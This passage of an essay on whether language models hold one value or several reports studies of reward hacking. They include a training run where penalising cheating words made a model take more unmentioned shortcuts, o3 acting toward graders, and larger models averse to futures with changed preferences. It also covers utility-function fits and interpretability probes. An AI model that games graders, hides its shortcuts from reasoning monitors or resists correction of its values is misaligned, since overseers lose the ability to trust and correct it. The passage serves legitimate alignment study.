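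Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any product. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

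Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and their number grew in line with the signs of cheating.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, shortcuts that the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but evidently in fewer words. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

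Reward thus weakened the habit of discussing shortcuts but not the habit of taking them. In shard theory's terms, credit assignment can change these habits separately, even when both concern the same act. The result is also a reason to distrust a model's own account of how many values it has, because training that rewards honest-sounding or single-minded reasoning could change that account without changing the model's motives.

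Even without such a penalty, a model's explanations can differ from its actions. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Conversely, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* raises the possibility that models trained to reason write more about their motives only because they write more overall, and that earlier versions had the same thoughts without expressing them.

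### Five hundred outcomes and one utility function

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one utility function could explain each model's answers to questions about its preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, the researchers described each outcome's utility with a bell curve, which has an average μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

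P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each σ² is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. If the averages are equal, it gives 50%.

The larger the model, the more accurately its utility function predicted answers that weren't used to fit it. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. If preferences were chosen by coin toss, 25% of triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible patterns among three options are circular.

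The fitted functions also predicted answers to open questions to some extent. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This partly supports Turner's fourth premise, that an agent with values has reason to protect them, though the models only answered questions about such futures and did nothing to prevent them.

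### Why a good fit doesn't show a single value

A single utility function would also perfectly fit the preferences of the agent with two values, friends and concerts. Mazeika and colleagues' method gives each of the 500 outcomes its own number regardless of why the model likes it, so a good fit doesn't show whether the ranking came from one value or many.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates between goods. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such rates don't prove that a model has several values, because a trader who wants only profit also has an exchange rate between bread and books.

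One of their tests at least partly separates means from ends. They described 20 simple processes, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two final ones. Suppose a model values a good ending at 10 and a bad one at 0, and the good ending follows the first starting situation 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the model cares about the starting situations only for where they lead, it should value them at 7 and 2. If it values the first at 9, the extra 2 suggests that it likes that situation for its own sake.

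Larger models came closer to the pattern expected if the starting situations were only means. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so it seems to reflect what the models believe about causes. This is evidence that large models treat some things as means to others, which the mouse probably couldn't do. It doesn't show how many final values the models have, because each process had its own endings and the researchers chose the values for those endings that fitted best.

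Some of the findings count against unity. GPT-4o's preferences between money now and money later closely matched a hyperbolic curve, as human preferences often do. On one such curve, a sum is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives.

| Choice | Smaller sum, sooner | Larger sum, later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,000 now: 1,000 | $1,200 in 3 months: 923 |
| A year in advance | $1,000 in 12 months: 455 | $1,200 in 15 months: 480 |

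An agent with these preferences might want only money, yet it plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes its mind when the smaller one is available. The two choices are a year apart, so a utility function fitted to the agent's answers on a single day would not reveal the conflict.

### Asking the same question differently

The method also removes some inconsistencies before they can be counted. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always chose the first option would pick each outcome half the time, so it would look indifferent in the combined data. This is a sensible way to remove a bias unrelated to the outcomes, but the fitted utilities therefore describe an average over several ways of asking.

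More importantly for context-bound values, all the questions used the same bare format. An agent that weighs its values differently at home and at work would look consistent if questioned only at home. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes likewise gave no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. A good fit in one format therefore doesn't rule out quite different preferences in another. GPT-4o itself may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, although its choices between pairs imply that it does.

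*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), a study of value preferences across responses of different lengths, tests for a related kind of instability. It measures how often models that have chosen between two actions in everyday dilemmas make the same choice again when the values behind each action are spelled out. Models generally became more consistent with size and with alignment training, though alignment training did not make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more consistent.

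This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more consistent. But a model that changes its decision when someone names the values at stake is hard to describe with one fixed ranking. It may have several values, and naming them may change which has more influence. It may also have misunderstood the dilemma at first, or guessed that the longer question called for a different kind of answer. It is similarly uncertain whether the mixtures of rankings that Chawla, Thompson and Young found reflect several values.

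### Measuring motives

Since different motives can produce the same behaviour, researchers have begun to look for evidence beyond models' ordinary answers. Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the versions that favoured graders and leadership. The result was less clear for the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favoured graders and the new training hadn't fully changed that.

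Other researchers look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal patterns that distinguished training tasks with more opportunities to cheat from those with fewer. When the researchers suppressed a pattern related to graders, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than the model's written reasoning, because the pattern affected behaviour whether or not the model mentioned graders.

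One proposal is to reconstruct the unwritten "constitution" that a model follows, including which drives override which. A model might be helpful until helping would hurt someone, and researchers could try to predict exactly when it would stop helping. They would learn more about plurality from this than from a single ranking, though a drive that another overrides may still be only a means of satisfying it.

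Implanting beliefs in a model could help show whether it values several things for their own sake. Suppose a model has been rewarded both for writing clear explanations and for flagging its own mistakes. Researchers could train one copy to believe that users and graders no longer care about clarity, and another to believe that they no longer care about flagged mistakes. If each copy kept up the behaviour it believed no one cared about, but gave up other behaviours that had stopped being useful, the model would probably value both clarity and flagging mistakes for their own sake. Running the same test on a version saved before reinforcement learning would help show whether those values came from reward or from earlier training.
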